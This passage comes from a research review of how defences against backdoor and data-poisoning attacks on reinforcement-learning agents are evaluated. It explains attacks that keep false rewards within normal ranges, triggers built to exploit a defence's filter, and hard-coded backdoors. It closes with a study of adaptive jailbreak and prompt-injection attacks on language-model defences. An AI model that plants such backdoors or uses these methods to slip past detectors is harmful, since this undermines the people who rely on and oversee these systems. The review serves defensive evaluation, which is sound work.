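The conclusion follows if the developer reuses the corrupted component. To support that assumption, Vyas and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that developers are reluctant to modify code, but one of them introduces Mamba, a type of neural network, and doesn't study how developers behave. A developer who retrained with a clean copy of the buffer would avoid the problem. The argument also doesn't apply to defences that don't retrain, such as the subspace method and BehaviorGuard. It is a good reason to check where software comes from, but it is weaker evidence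 against BIRD and SHINE than the InfrectroRL results.

### Rewards within the normal range

TrojDRL and SleeperNets often need rewards that could never occur in the real environment. Rathbun and colleagues show why with a small example, which is easy to restate for the delivery robot. At a junction, the robot can drive on or turn into the depot. If it drives on, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it turns into the depot, the round ends and it receives nothing. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, driving on is worth

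0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9,

and turning into the depot is worth 0.

An attacker wants the robot to turn into the depot whenever the junction sign has a sticker on it. With TrojDRL, the false reward is +c for turning in and −c for driving on. Turning in is then worth c and driving on is worth 9 − c, so the attack works only if c is greater than 4.5. With SleeperNets, the false rewards are +1 for turning in and −9 for driving on. The −9 cancels the value of driving on, so turning in is worth 1, driving on is worth 0, and the attack works.

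The necessary rewards grow quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, driving on is worth 99, c must exceed 49.5, and the SleeperNets penalty is −99.

A simple filter can catch both attacks by flagging every reward below 0 or above 1. It raises no false alarms, because true rewards never leave that range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where true rewards also lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues observed false rewards from −5 to +6. Many training programs already limit rewards to a fixed range. The attacker could then offer the robot at most 1 for turning in, compared with 9 for driving on, so the robot would drive on.

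Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues' attack, avoids the problem by falsifying the record of what the agent did. Suppose the robot drives on and earns its usual rewards. The attacker changes the stored record to show that the sticker was on the sign and the robot turned into the depot. In the record, turning in now leads to all the later rewards that came from driving on. The attacker also raises the immediate reward to 1, so turning in appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for driving on. Every reward is still between 0 and 1, so the filter flags none of them.

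Q-Incept needs the false record of actions to work well. When Rathbun and colleagues ran it without changing any actions on CAGE-2, a task in which the agent defends a computer network, its success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack.

#### Why the environment matters

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks in seven environments and kept all false rewards within the range of the true rewards seen so far. They trained each agent with five random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rates, with separate results for two poisoning rates in Frogger.

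| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Frogger | 0.1% | 89.5% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
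| Highway Merge (driving) | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The three attacks look equally strong in Breakout, but in Frogger, at the higher poisoning rate, one always succeeds and the other two almost never do. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that individual actions matter little in Breakout, where the player can often stand still for several steps without harm. In Frogger, one move down at the wrong moment can end the game, so getting an agent to make that move is much harder.

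A designer therefore learns little from Breakout about which of these attacks is the most dangerous. The reward filter catches TrojDRL and SleeperNets in their original forms, but an attacker can keep the rewards within the normal range and still succeed almost every time in Breakout. A designer who tested only the original forms would wrongly conclude that the filter stops both attacks.

In environments such as Highway Merge, an attack can be too weak to test a defence. TrojDRL with bounded rewards succeeds there in only 1.2% of cases even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would appear to work. Results for a defence should therefore always include each attack's success rate on an undefended agent.

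In Frogger, as in the bandit experiment, a larger poisoning budget did not make the test stronger. When the share of poisoned steps rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 45.9% to zero and TrojDRL's from 44.0% to 4.4%. Rathbun and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it means that both attacks at 0.3% are far weaker than the strongest that budget permits, since an attacker could choose to poison fewer steps.

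### A trigger built around the defence

Rathbun and colleagues also tested the subspace method against Q-Incept on Q\*bert. This defence has a threshold that controls how much of each observation it removes. When the trigger was an ordinary patch, one threshold setting reduced the attack success rate to 18% and kept the return high.

However, the filter did not remove the patch completely and left a large smudge in the corner of the image. In the defence-aware version, the attacker trained the agent to respond to the smudge. At test time, the filter turned the original patch into this new trigger, so the defence helped to activate the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues found no threshold that gave both a low attack success rate and a high return for the agent.

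This is strong evidence against the method in that game. Bharti and colleagues had claimed that a suitable threshold always exists under their assumptions, so at least one of those assumptions must fail in Q\*bert. According to Vyas and colleagues, two studies from 2024, including the BadRL paper, had already shown that the method fails against more sophisticated triggers.

*BehaviorGuard* reports that the subspace method also harms performance when there is no attack, reducing the average return from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders. These figures come from the designers of a rival defence, and a different threshold might have done less damage, but losing more than half the return is a serious drawback.

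Rathbun and colleagues did not run BIRD, so they go too far in concluding that they have shown the shortcomings of "universal" defences like it. They argue that BIRD shares the weakness because it also depends on finding a trigger.

### Partial failures

BehaviorGuard tests BIRD and SHINE against a bounded-reward attack based on the work of Rathbun and colleagues. It also uses two attacks with sequential triggers. The single-agent trigger is a patch that moves clockwise around the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the team trigger is a pattern in the actions of several agents.

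Their measure is the share of the lost return that a defence recovers,

recovery = (defended return − poisoned return) / (clean return − poisoned return).

A value of 0 means the defence had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean return. The table shows averages over environments, and the first column covers TrojDRL, BackdooRL and MARNet.

| Defence | Usual attacks | Bounded rewards | Sequential, single agent | Sequential, team |
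|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SHINE | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

BIRD and SHINE are less effective against the newer attacks, but they still recover well over half of the lost return, whereas they collapse under InfrectroRL. The bounded-reward attack, which still works through the training data, weakens both defences more than the sequential attacks do. This fits the explanation that BIRD and SHINE depend heavily on unusual rewards.

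Recovery reflects general improvement in play as well as removal of the backdoor, so a defence could score close to 1 while part of the backdoor remained. In Breakout, the clean agent averaged 445, the poisoned agent 33 and the agent protected by BehaviorGuard 518, so recovery was (518 − 33) / (445 − 33) = 1.18. The protected agent played better with the trigger present than the clean agent did without it. The BehaviorGuard paper attributes such results to a regularising effect.

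BehaviorGuard also understates how well SHINE copes with an unfamiliar trigger. It says that SHINE struggles with the sequential triggers in two-player games, but in the paper's own results, SHINE raised the victim's win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass from 18.3% to 47.2%, compared with 48.7% for the original agent without a trigger. SHINE's worst result was in Run-To-Goal-Ants, where it still recovered about 85% of the lost win rate.

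#### Backdoors that the agent never learned

*PolicyGuard* includes a test that changes how the backdoor is stored but keeps the same trigger. In a normal TrojDRL or BackdooRL attack, one network learns both the good and the bad behaviour. *PolicyGuard* also tests "hard-coded" versions, in which a simple rule switches from a clean policy to a separate, failing one when the trigger appears. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. STRIP is a defence that *PolicyGuard* adapted from image classification.

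| Defence | Attack | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | TrojDRL | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| PolicyGuard | TrojDRL | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| PolicyCleanse | BackdooRL | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | BackdooRL | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | BackdooRL | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP is the best detector of learned TrojDRL backdoors but does no better than guessing when the backdoor is hard-coded. PolicyCleanse also falls to chance on hard-coded backdoors. PolicyGuard explains that methods which search for a trigger by optimisation need a backdoor that the network has learned, and have nothing to optimise when the backdoor is a hard-coded rule.

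SHINE's AUROC does not drop, even though it also looks for a trigger, so defences that look for triggers are not always more fragile than those that watch behaviour. This result is compatible with SHINE's failure against InfrectroRL, because AUROC measures whether SHINE can identify affected steps, while Vyas and colleagues measured whether the agent played well after SHINE had tried to remove the backdoor.

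Hard-coded backdoors are a realistic threat when a customer can use an agent only through an interface, because a customer with the program's code might find the rule and the second policy by reading it.

### Attacks without false rewards

Two further attacks remove clues that many defences use. One is Daze, the simulator attack from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. In the delivery robot's case, the company could check every reward and find them all correct, because the attack falsifies how the simulated town responds to the robot. A filter for impossible rewards would find nothing, however narrow a range of rewards the company allowed.

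SCAB, the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, requires even less access. *BehaviorGuard* says the attacker plants the backdoor through pre-trained agents that interact using legitimate actions, and doesn't need to alter observations or rewards. In BackdooRL, by contrast, the opponent's moves activate the backdoor, but the attacker also controls the victim's training.

SCAB poses a particular problem for the subspace method, which assumes that the trigger looks unlike normal observations. SCAB's trigger is another agent's legitimate moves, which can also occur in normal play. Removing these moves from the observation would also remove information that the victim needs, such as the position of another vehicle at a junction.

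Both attacks weaken a common argument for testing defences narrowly, that attackers rarely have full access to training. A developer who protects the reward function and the training data can still download a simulator or train against somebody else's agent. None of the four papers tests a named defence against either attack.

### The case for monitoring behaviour

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard look for unusual behaviour in the agent, so they don't need to anticipate the trigger. This is a good approach to the growing variety of triggers. An attacker can choose almost any patch, texture or sequence of moves, but a backdoor does harm only if the agent eventually acts differently.

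Some evidence supports this view. BehaviorGuard had the highest recovery against all three of the newer attacks in its designers' comparison, and PolicyGuard was equally good at detecting learned and hard-coded backdoors. BehaviorGuard is also fast, and a faster defence is easier to test broadly. In a timing test that included 1,000 episodes of play, it took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for the subspace method and 6.8 hours for SHINE. At those rates, testing ten attacks in four games would take about 23 hours for BehaviorGuard and 270 hours for SHINE.

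A defence that does not depend on the trigger may still depend on the attack. BehaviorGuard argues that a backdoor inevitably changes an agent's action probabilities, even when no trigger is present. It bases this on TrojDRL and BackdooRL, in which one network learns two conflicting tasks. The claim is false for PolicyGuard's hard-coded backdoors, because the agent runs an unchanged clean policy until the trigger appears. InfrectroRL may also leave very little to detect before the trigger appears, since Vyas and colleagues found that the agents it altered kept 100% of their clean performance in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. BehaviorGuard might still catch either attack once the trigger is active, but it was not tested on them.

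Backdoors can also change behaviour in different ways. In Atari games, they spread the drift scores out, whereas in two-player games BackdooRL made them unusually concentrated. For two-player games, BehaviorGuard uses an additional statistic that tracks how quickly the distribution of scores changes. Without it, AUROC fell from 0.96–0.98 to 0.80–0.84. BehaviorGuard did not have to recognise BackdooRL's trigger, but it did need adjusting for two-player games.

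PolicyGuard performs respectably against Q-Incept but still makes many errors. In Pong, it detected 75% of the affected steps and raised a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones. Its validation used equal numbers of benign and backdoored examples, but triggers would probably be rare in practice. If 100 out of 10,000 steps were affected, PolicyGuard would, at the same rates, catch about 75 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 14 would be genuine, and a delivery robot that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every nine steps.

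Of the two defences, only PolicyGuard was tested against a defence-aware attack, an attempt to train a BackdooRL backdoor whose actions would look normal to the detector. In two games, the backdoor failed to take hold unless the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data. Above that level, the agent played noticeably worse and its uncertainty scores rose. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack method, and at lower poisoning rates there was no working backdoor on which to test the detector. BehaviorGuard was not tested against attacks that deliberately minimise drift, which the paper leaves to future work.

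These papers do not test PolicyGuard or BehaviorGuard against InfrectroRL, TrojanentRL, BadRL, SleeperNets, Daze or SCAB. They also do not test PolicyGuard against MARNet or the sequential-patch and team attacks, or BehaviorGuard against hard-coded backdoors.

The choice of environments may matter as much as the missing attacks. BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five suspicious steps in a row. This is reasonable in the games its designers used, and *PolicyGuard* reports that a backdoored agent typically fails only after at least seven consecutive bad actions in Atari games and ten in the two-player games. In Frogger, one bad action can be enough. Rathbun and colleagues also note that an episode of Highway Merge ends as soon as the car crashes. Intervening after five bad steps could be too late in both environments, and neither BehaviorGuard nor PolicyGuard has been tested in either.

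## Does resistance to one kind of corrupted data carry over to others?

Most backdoor attacks need carefully chosen false data, but cruder corruption can also ruin what an agent learns. It can come from a faulty sensor or from a saboteur who only wants the agent to fail. The most systematic tests of such corruption are in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of data.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, ran the same learning methods on logs with different parts corrupted. Resistance to one kind of corruption carried over poorly to others. A method called EDAC coped best with random noise in the recorded actions, with an average score of 77 on a scale where an expert scores 100, but it scored 1 with random noise in the observations.

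### Eight ways to corrupt a log

Each record in the delivery robot's log contains an observation s, an action a, a reward r and the next observation s′. If s′ is false, the record gives the wrong transition. Yang and colleagues corrupt each of the four parts separately, once with random noise and once adversarially, for eight conditions in total. The corruption budget is set by the share of records corrupted, c, and the size of each change, ε. In the main tests, c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

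Random corruption of an action replaces a with

â = a + λ × std(a), with λ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε,

where std(a) is the standard deviation of that action across the log. The adversarial version stays within the same limits but searches for the most harmful value:

â = the action within ε × std(a) of a that gives the lowest Q(s, â).

Here Q is the return predicted by a proxy network, which stands in for the learner under attack. The researchers train this network beforehand on clean data.

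Suppose the robot steered at 10° round a bend, and steering angles in the log have a standard deviation of 4°. Random corruption replaces the 10° with a random angle between 6° and 14°. Adversarial corruption replaces it with the angle in that range that has the lowest return predicted by the proxy. If the proxy predicts a return of 50 at 6°, 60 at 10° and a minimum of 30 at 14°, the log will show 14°. The record still contains the reward and next position that 10° produced, so the robot learns that steering at 14° worked well.

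Corruption of the two observations follows the same pattern, but corruption of rewards does not. Random corruption replaces the reward with a number between −30ε and 30ε. Adversarial corruption involves no search. It multiplies the reward by −ε, so at ε = 1 a reward of +10 for a delivered parcel becomes −10.

Each log recorded an agent that was still learning to control one of three simulated walking or running robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper. Agents trained on corrupted versions of these logs then ran in a clean environment. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, with four random seeds for each.

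| Corrupted part | Type | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Random | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Observation | Adversarial | 22.9 | 12.4 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | Random | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Action | Adversarial | 11.6 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | Random | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
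| Reward | Adversarial | 23.8 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Transition | Random | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Transition | Adversarial | 23.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

EDAC and CQL both make pessimistic predictions about actions that the log doesn't cover. This is sensible with clean data but gives little protection when the log itself is corrupted. CQL copes well with random reward corruption but fails under either kind of transition corruption. Testing only random noise in the actions would have led a designer to pick EDAC, and testing only random noise in the rewards would have shown little difference between CQL and IQL.

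The average score of behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, falls by only 0.4% under random corruption. However, half of the conditions cannot affect it, because it never uses rewards or next observations. Its score is also low to begin with, because it copies the log's bad actions along with the good ones.

### What Robust IQL changes

IQL, short for implicit Q-learning, predicts returns for recorded actions and then copies those actions with different weights. An action that turned out better than expected gets more weight, according to

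weight = exp(β × advantage),

where the advantage is the predicted return of the action minus the predicted return of the state. With β = 3, the value used in the study, an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of about 4.5 and an advantage of −0.5 gives about 0.2.

IQL seems to be fairly robust because it copies actions from the log. When Yang and colleagues kept IQL's method of predicting returns but let the agent choose whatever action had the highest prediction, its score fell almost to zero under mixed corruption. An agent that chooses this way will favour actions whose returns are overestimated, whereas copying limits it to actions that appear in the log.

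Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the return that IQL loses to corruption. The relevant term grows with √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of records. It approaches zero as the log grows only if ζ grows more slowly than N. If a fixed 30% of records are false, ζ grows in proportion to N, so the bound doesn't guarantee that more data will help.

Transition corruption remains IQL's great weakness. On Hopper, it scored 1.3 under both the random and the adversarial version. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to the targets that IQL learns from,

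target = r + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the return it expects from the next state. A false next state can have a wildly wrong value, which produces a few extreme targets. IQL squares its errors, so those few targets dominate the learning. Reward corruption did not distort the targets in this way.

Robust IQL therefore replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is x²/(2δ) for errors x up to δ in size and |x| − δ/2 for larger ones. With δ = 1, an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, instead of 50 under the squared loss x²/2. More importantly, its gradient is no larger than that of an error of 1, so it shifts the prediction no more during training.

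The second change is to how IQL combines its predictions of returns. IQL trains two networks and uses the lower prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ on false records, so this rule gives those records lower values, which helps under most of the conditions. It does harm under transition corruption, because each low prediction feeds into later targets and the values keep falling. Robust IQL trains three or five networks and uses a quantile less extreme than the minimum. If five networks predict 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the minimum is 2 but the 0.25 quantile is 6.

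Finally, Robust IQL rescales the observations to a common mean and spread, so that a quantity with large values doesn't dominate the others. Earlier work found that rescaling helped little on clean data, but it helped IQL in most of the corrupted conditions. In tests that removed one change at a time, the Huber loss made the largest difference.

Robust IQL raises the average score from 43.6 to 60.0 under random corruption and from 33.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption. On Hopper with random transition corruption, it scores 51.5, compared with 1.3 for IQL. Its performance is also far more even across types of corruption than that of its rivals, and its lowest average in the table is 39.4, for random noise in the observations.

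Yang and colleagues chose the number of networks, the quantile and δ separately for each robot and each corrupted part, so the column labelled "Robust IQL" doesn't describe one fixed learner. In the random tests, δ was 0.1 for corrupted observations on all three robots and 3.0 for corrupted rewards on two of them. A delivery company with a suspect log would rarely know which part was false, so it could not choose the settings this way. A simple test would be to fix one group of settings in advance and run it under all eight conditions. Until someone does that, the results show that the method can resist each corruption, but not that one trained system can resist them all.

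### Corrupting everything at once

A damaged log could easily have errors in several parts. Yang and colleagues tested a random mixture of errors, corrupting each of the four parts independently in 10% or 20% of records. Robust IQL still performed much better than the other methods.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group led by a different Yang, introduced a defence called TRACER. Its main test was simultaneous corruption, with all four parts of the data corrupted at a rate of 30%, both randomly and adversarially.

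IQL predicts a single return for each action, whereas TRACER predicts a distribution of returns and treats the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence about it. A false record should widen the distribution. TRACER measures this width by the distribution's entropy, H, and multiplies part of the record's loss by 1/exp(H), so that part counts about 14% as much at H = 2 as at H = 0.

The table compares averages over the same three robots.

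| Learner | One part, random | One part, adversarial | All parts, random | All parts, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 15.7 |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 23.3 | 17.3 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 28.5 | 20.6 |

Robust IQL outscores plain IQL by 16 to 23 points when one of the four parts of the data is corrupted, but by only about 2 when all four are. On Walker2d, its lowest score under adversarial corruption of a single part was 60.6. With all four parts corrupted, it scored 9.2, below plain IQL's 16.6. Testing only the eight separate conditions would not have revealed this drop.

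However, mixing the corruptions also increased the number of corrupted records. If the researcher picks 30% of records separately for each part, as in the original mixed test, about 76% of records (1 − 0.7⁴) have at least one false part. The agents may have struggled because the corruption was mixed or because there was so much of it. A mixture at a rate of 10% would corrupt about 34% of records and make a fairer comparison with a single corruption at 30%. Robust IQL did well in its designers' mixed tests at the 10% rate, which suggests that the amount of corruption explains part of the collapse. A rival group may also have failed to find the best settings for Robust IQL.

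Under simultaneous corruption, TRACER averaged 24.5, which is 4.3 points (21%) higher than Robust IQL but still a poor score. Behaviour cloning, which has no defence, averaged 16.0. Under single corruptions, TRACER's advantage over Robust IQL is only 1 or 2 points. I would be reluctant to call any of these methods robust to simultaneous corruption at this corruption rate.

There is some evidence that entropy identifies false data. Yang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and found that the corrupted half had the higher average entropy more and more often as training went on. However, averages over 32 records are much easier to tell apart than single records, and the test used the same kinds of noise as the main experiments. If an attacker consistently reversed the delivery scores on one street, the false records would agree with each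 other, and there would be no obvious reason for the predicted returns to spread out. Koh and colleagues exploited a similar weakness when they grouped false records together to get them past filters.

### Learning without predicted returns

IQL, Robust IQL and TRACER all learn to predict returns, and bad predictions cause many of their failures. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that does not predict returns. Some of the team also worked on Robust IQL.

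A Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence. At each step, it predicts the logged action from the reward still to come, the current state and the earlier steps. After training, the operator specifies a high total reward, and the network outputs actions that would usually go with it.

Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer adds three protections. During training it randomly blanks out some of the network's internal features, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. It gives less weight to records it predicts badly, using

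weight = exp(−β × error²).

With β = 1, an error of 0.5 reduces the weight to 78% and an error of 2 reduces it to about 2%. Halfway through training, the method also starts replacing recorded actions or rewards that are very far from its predictions. This permanently changes the log, so it could erase an unusual but correct action, such as a detour round a closed road, along with the false ones.

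Xu and colleagues' test has only three parts that an attacker can corrupt. They store whole trajectories, in which each step's next observation is also the following step's observation, so an attacker cannot change one without changing the other, as was possible in the earlier protocol. They also use small datasets, made up of 10% of the walking-robot data, 1% of the simulated-hand data, and a set of kitchen tasks. The table shows average scores over nine tasks.

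| Corrupted part | Type | Behaviour cloning | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Random | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| State | Adversarial | 31.2 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Action | Random | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Action | Adversarial | 6.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Reward | Random | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Reward | Adversarial | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

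Robust IQL, which led every other method by a wide margin on the full logs, now averages slightly less than behaviour cloning under random corruption (29.3 compared with 31.1). The ordinary Decision Transformer beats both without any protection. It is weakest against adversarial corruption of actions, presumably because it is trained to reproduce the recorded actions. Adding the three protections doubles its score under that kind of corruption.

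Which defence scores higher depends on the amount of data as well as on which part of it is corrupted. With the full walking-robot logs, Robust IQL scores higher than the Robust Decision Transformer when actions (57.8 compared with 54.0) or rewards (60.4 compared with 59.0) are corrupted, but much lower when states are corrupted (22.7 compared with 46.9). These scores may understate Robust IQL, because Xu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 rounds instead of the original 3,000 and acknowledge that it may need longer on full logs.

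Xu and colleagues also gave the Robust Decision Transformer help that a real user might lack, because they switched on action correction only when actions were corrupted and reward correction only when rewards were corrupted. However, they chose settings for a whole group of tasks, which gives less of an advantage than tuning for every robot. In a mixed test with all three parts of the data corrupted at a rate of 30%, it outscored every other method on every task. In the kitchen and hand tasks, it scored roughly twice as high as Robust IQL and the ordinary Decision Transformer under adversarial corruption.

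Xu and colleagues also combined poisoning with a test-time attack by training agents on corrupted logs and then disturbing their observations during use. RORL, a defence built for disturbed observations, failed on these tasks because its training data was corrupted. The Robust Decision Transformer coped with both problems, at least in the kitchen and hand tasks. Xu and colleagues leave improvements on the walking robots to future work.

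### The size of the corruption

Yang and colleagues multiplied the range of the random reward corruption by 30 because, they explain, offline learners tend to withstand small random errors in rewards but fail under large ones. Xu and colleagues kept the same multiplier. Without it, almost any learner, with or without a defence, would have appeared to resist reward corruption.

An ε of 1 means one standard deviation for observations and actions but 30 points for rewards. The rows of the tables are therefore not on a common scale, so readers can't conclude from them that a learner resists false rewards better than false transitions. A different multiplier could reverse the difference.

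Large errors are also easy to catch. The delivery robot's true rewards range from −5 for a collision to +10 for a parcel, while the false rewards are random numbers between −30 and 30. Only a quarter of these fall within the true range, so a simple range check would remove the other three quarters. A defence that does well on this test may do little more than ignore impossible values.

The adversarial reward corruption can be weak for a different reason. It multiplies the reward by −1, which leaves a reward of 0 unchanged. If the robot's reward is 0 on most steps, a nominal corruption rate of 30% may alter very few records. Xu and colleagues describe the rewards in their kitchen tasks as sparse, so this problem probably affects part of their test. Reporting how many values changed, and by how much, would reveal it.

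The share of corrupted records matters too, so testing only at a rate of 30% would miss how methods behave at lower and higher rates. EDAC is already highly sensitive at 10% when the observations, rewards or transitions are corrupted. The Robust Decision Transformer holds up well at rates from 0 to 50% in most conditions but declines at high rates of state corruption.

### What "adversarial" means in these tests

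An optimal attacker can always do at least as much damage as random noise within the same budget, because it could choose the same noise. For observations, the protocol gives random and adversarial corruption the same budget. Yet every learner in the first table has a higher average under adversarial corruption of observations than under random corruption. CQL's average rises from 23.7 under random corruption to 48.3 under adversarial corruption. The four learners in Xu and colleagues' table show the same pattern for states, with a different proxy. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but their consistent direction is hard to dismiss.

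EDAC is the most telling case because Yang and colleagues used an EDAC network as their proxy. On Hopper, EDAC scored 1.0 with random observations and 36.2 with observations chosen to minimise the proxy's predictions. The search did lower those predictions, but they were a poor guide to what would damage a newly trained agent.

The proxy works much better for actions. Adversarial corruption cuts IQL's average from 63.3 to 31.0 and behaviour cloning's from 25.7 to 11.6. This is probably because both methods copy recorded actions, so replacing a good action with a bad one harms them directly. Making a state look unpromising has a less predictable effect.

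Using a fixed proxy makes sense because it takes little compute, gives every learner the same false data, and resembles an attacker who doesn't know which learner the company uses. But it makes the label "adversarial" misleading. Yang and colleagues trained their proxy on clean data without any of Robust IQL's protections, and Xu and colleagues used an ordinary IQL network. Neither attack was defence-aware, because neither accounted for the Huber loss, the quantile rule or the correction of records.

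The attacks have other limits. They corrupt records at random, although an attacker could concentrate on the junctions where a mistake does the most harm. They change each record separately, without making the false records consistent with one another. And they are designed to do general damage, so they don't test whether someone could steer the robot past a particular shop or plant a backdoor. High scores in these tests are good evidence that a defence resists noisy logs, but weaker evidence that it resists an intelligent attacker.

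### A radio network with a reward filter

Defences for particular applications often cover only one kind of corruption. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, study an agent that controls a radio transmitter and a panel that reflects its signal around obstacles. The agent learns to raise data rates for the transmitter's users without interfering with licensed users of the same frequencies.

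Tashman and Cherkaoui defend against false rewards by limiting each reward to a fixed range and filtering out statistical outliers using the mean and variance. They wanted a method fast enough for real-time use, because existing defences often need heavy computation or several training environments. They report that the defence maintains the users' performance under attack. However, it covers only rewards, so an attacker who falsified the radio channel measurements would bypass it.

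Even among reward attacks, a filter that stops one kind of false reward may miss another. Suppose that true rewards average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter rejects anything outside the range from 3 to 9. Tripling a typical reward gives 18 and inverting it gives −6, so the filter rejects both. But if the false reward is 12 − r, where r is the true reward, a good result of 7.5 becomes 4.5 and a bad result of 4.5 becomes 7.5. Both pass the filter, and the mean and variance of the rewards stay the same, but the agent learns to prefer the worse settings. If the true rewards averaged 0, plain inversion would have this effect, so a filter could catch inverted rewards in one environment and miss nearly all of them in another.

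## Can an attack built against the defence replace a list of attacks?

The attacks on offline learners were built without regard to the defences, so a designer might reasonably replace such attacks with one strong attack built against the defence. Researchers who test image classifiers have debated this choice for years. Much of their reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, but strong poisoning attacks are harder to find there because the attacker doesn't know how well a poison works until an agent has trained on it.

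### The argument over image classifiers

The argument concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Designers tested early defences against fixed and fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks soon broke them. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients* argued for testing each defence with attacks built against it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

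The main argument for defence-aware attacks is that researchers tuned the existing attacks on existing defences, so the same settings may work badly on a new one. Many attacks also follow the gradient of the classifier's error to find inputs that fool it, and a defence that happens to scramble the gradient stops the search without removing any of those inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore calls tests with attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

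Defence-aware testing did not reliably show whether a defence worked, because designers often did it badly. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all of the defences had already faced defence-aware attacks from their own designers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' own, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of attack. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail in general.

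Croce and Hein concluded in 2020 that a defence's score against hand-built attacks depends partly on the attacker's skill and patience, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Their AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of attacks with no settings for the user to choose, so designers cannot weaken the test by configuring it poorly. They argued that it gives results comparable to those of hand-built attacks. But the ensemble is the same for every defence, so a defence that happens to disrupt all of its attacks will look robust.

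The two positions are compatible in practice. A fixed ensemble is a good minimum test, and a defence that survives it is worth testing with a hand-built attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends several attacks, but it prefers a short table of different attacks, each adapted to the defence, to a huge table of similar ones. None of the poisoning tests in the earlier sections used a standard ensemble like AutoAttack, so designers who skip the hand-built attack have not run even that minimum test.

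### The same mistake with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models have forgotten these lessons. The paper studies defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain harmful answers, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. Designers usually test such defences on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search not adapted to the defence.

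Nasr and colleagues attacked each of twelve defences with the method they thought most likely to work. They chose from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search procedure and human attackers recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, and they set no tight limit on computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences.

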